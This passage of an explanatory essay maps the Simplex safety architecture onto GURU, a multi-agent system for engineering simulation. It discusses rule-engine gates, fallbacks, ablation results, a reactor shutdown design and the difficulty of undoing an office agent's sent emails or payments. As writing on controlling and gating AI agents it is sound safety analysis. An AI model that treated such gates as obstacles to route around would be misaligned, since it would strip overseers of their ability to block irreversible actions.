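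GURU departs further from the original Simplex architecture. It is a multi-agent system that runs engineering software and is meant eventually to help control physical equipment. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., November 2026) describes the system as applying Simplex across a whole hierarchy of agents. Learned agents take the place of the advanced controller, and a "rules engine" acts as the decision module. The trusted tier is an established program, such as one that calculates airflow or a satellite's path.

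GURU's best-developed use is simulating the air around an aircraft. Learned agents choose the settings and help build the grid of small cells on which the calculation runs. The parts correspond to those of Simplex only loosely:

| Simplex part | Car approaching a wall | GURU simulating airflow |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Equations for speed and distance | Records of the settings with their units, and rules about them |
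| Recoverable region | States from which braking avoids the wall | Limits on the settings and on the quality of the grid |
| Baseline controller | Full braking | A flow solver, which shows whether the set-up worked |
| Safe default | Standing still | Rejecting the simulation |

The limits in the second row are a constraint set, not a recoverable region, because they don't describe where a fallback could still recover. The solver is more like the acceptance test in a recovery block than a baseline controller. If a learned agent chooses bad settings, the solver can fail to reach an answer, but it cannot choose better settings and finish the job. Such a test is enough here because a failed simulation wastes only computing time. In one case, a learned agent was 90% confident in settings that failed in the solver.

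The most direct evidence about the rules engine comes from an experiment on 312 aircraft surfaces. Turning off the symbolic rules reduced a score for how well the grids captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft from 98% to 85%. Turning off two of the learned parts, one at a time, reduced the score more, by 23 and 18 points. The experiment used an older grid generator, and it measured the quality of the grids without testing whether a fallback could rescue a system in danger.

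The language models in GURU mostly translate people's requests into the system's internal format. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that such models should not make any consequential safety decisions. In the test closest to an ordinary language-model agent, models operated ParaView, a program for displaying simulation results. Extra training and a searchable store of knowledge about the program raised their success rate from 54.7% to 74.7%. The improvement came from making the agents more capable, not from a switch or a fallback. The researchers also found that a run without errors could still fail, which is again the problem of incomplete rules.

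A nuclear reactor would fit Simplex much better because it has well-tested physical models and a natural fallback, shutdown. GURU's design would block any command predicted to push the reactor past its temperature or reactivity limits, apply a conventional protective action and alert a person. Grosvenor and colleagues have simulated a controller that plans with a simplified physical model, but they list the separate gate that would reject its unsafe commands as a research target. They also have not yet given every agent in the system a way to refuse a task and hand it to a trusted fallback.

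An agent that works on a company's files and email has no equations of motion. The nearest thing to a recoverable region would be the set of situations that someone could still undo, and the nearest thing to a baseline controller would be a program that stops the agent and restores a backup. This could work well for files on an isolated computer, but restoring the computer does not reverse an email or a payment that the agent has already sent. The switch would have to evaluate the message before it was sent, which would require predicting how the recipient would respond.
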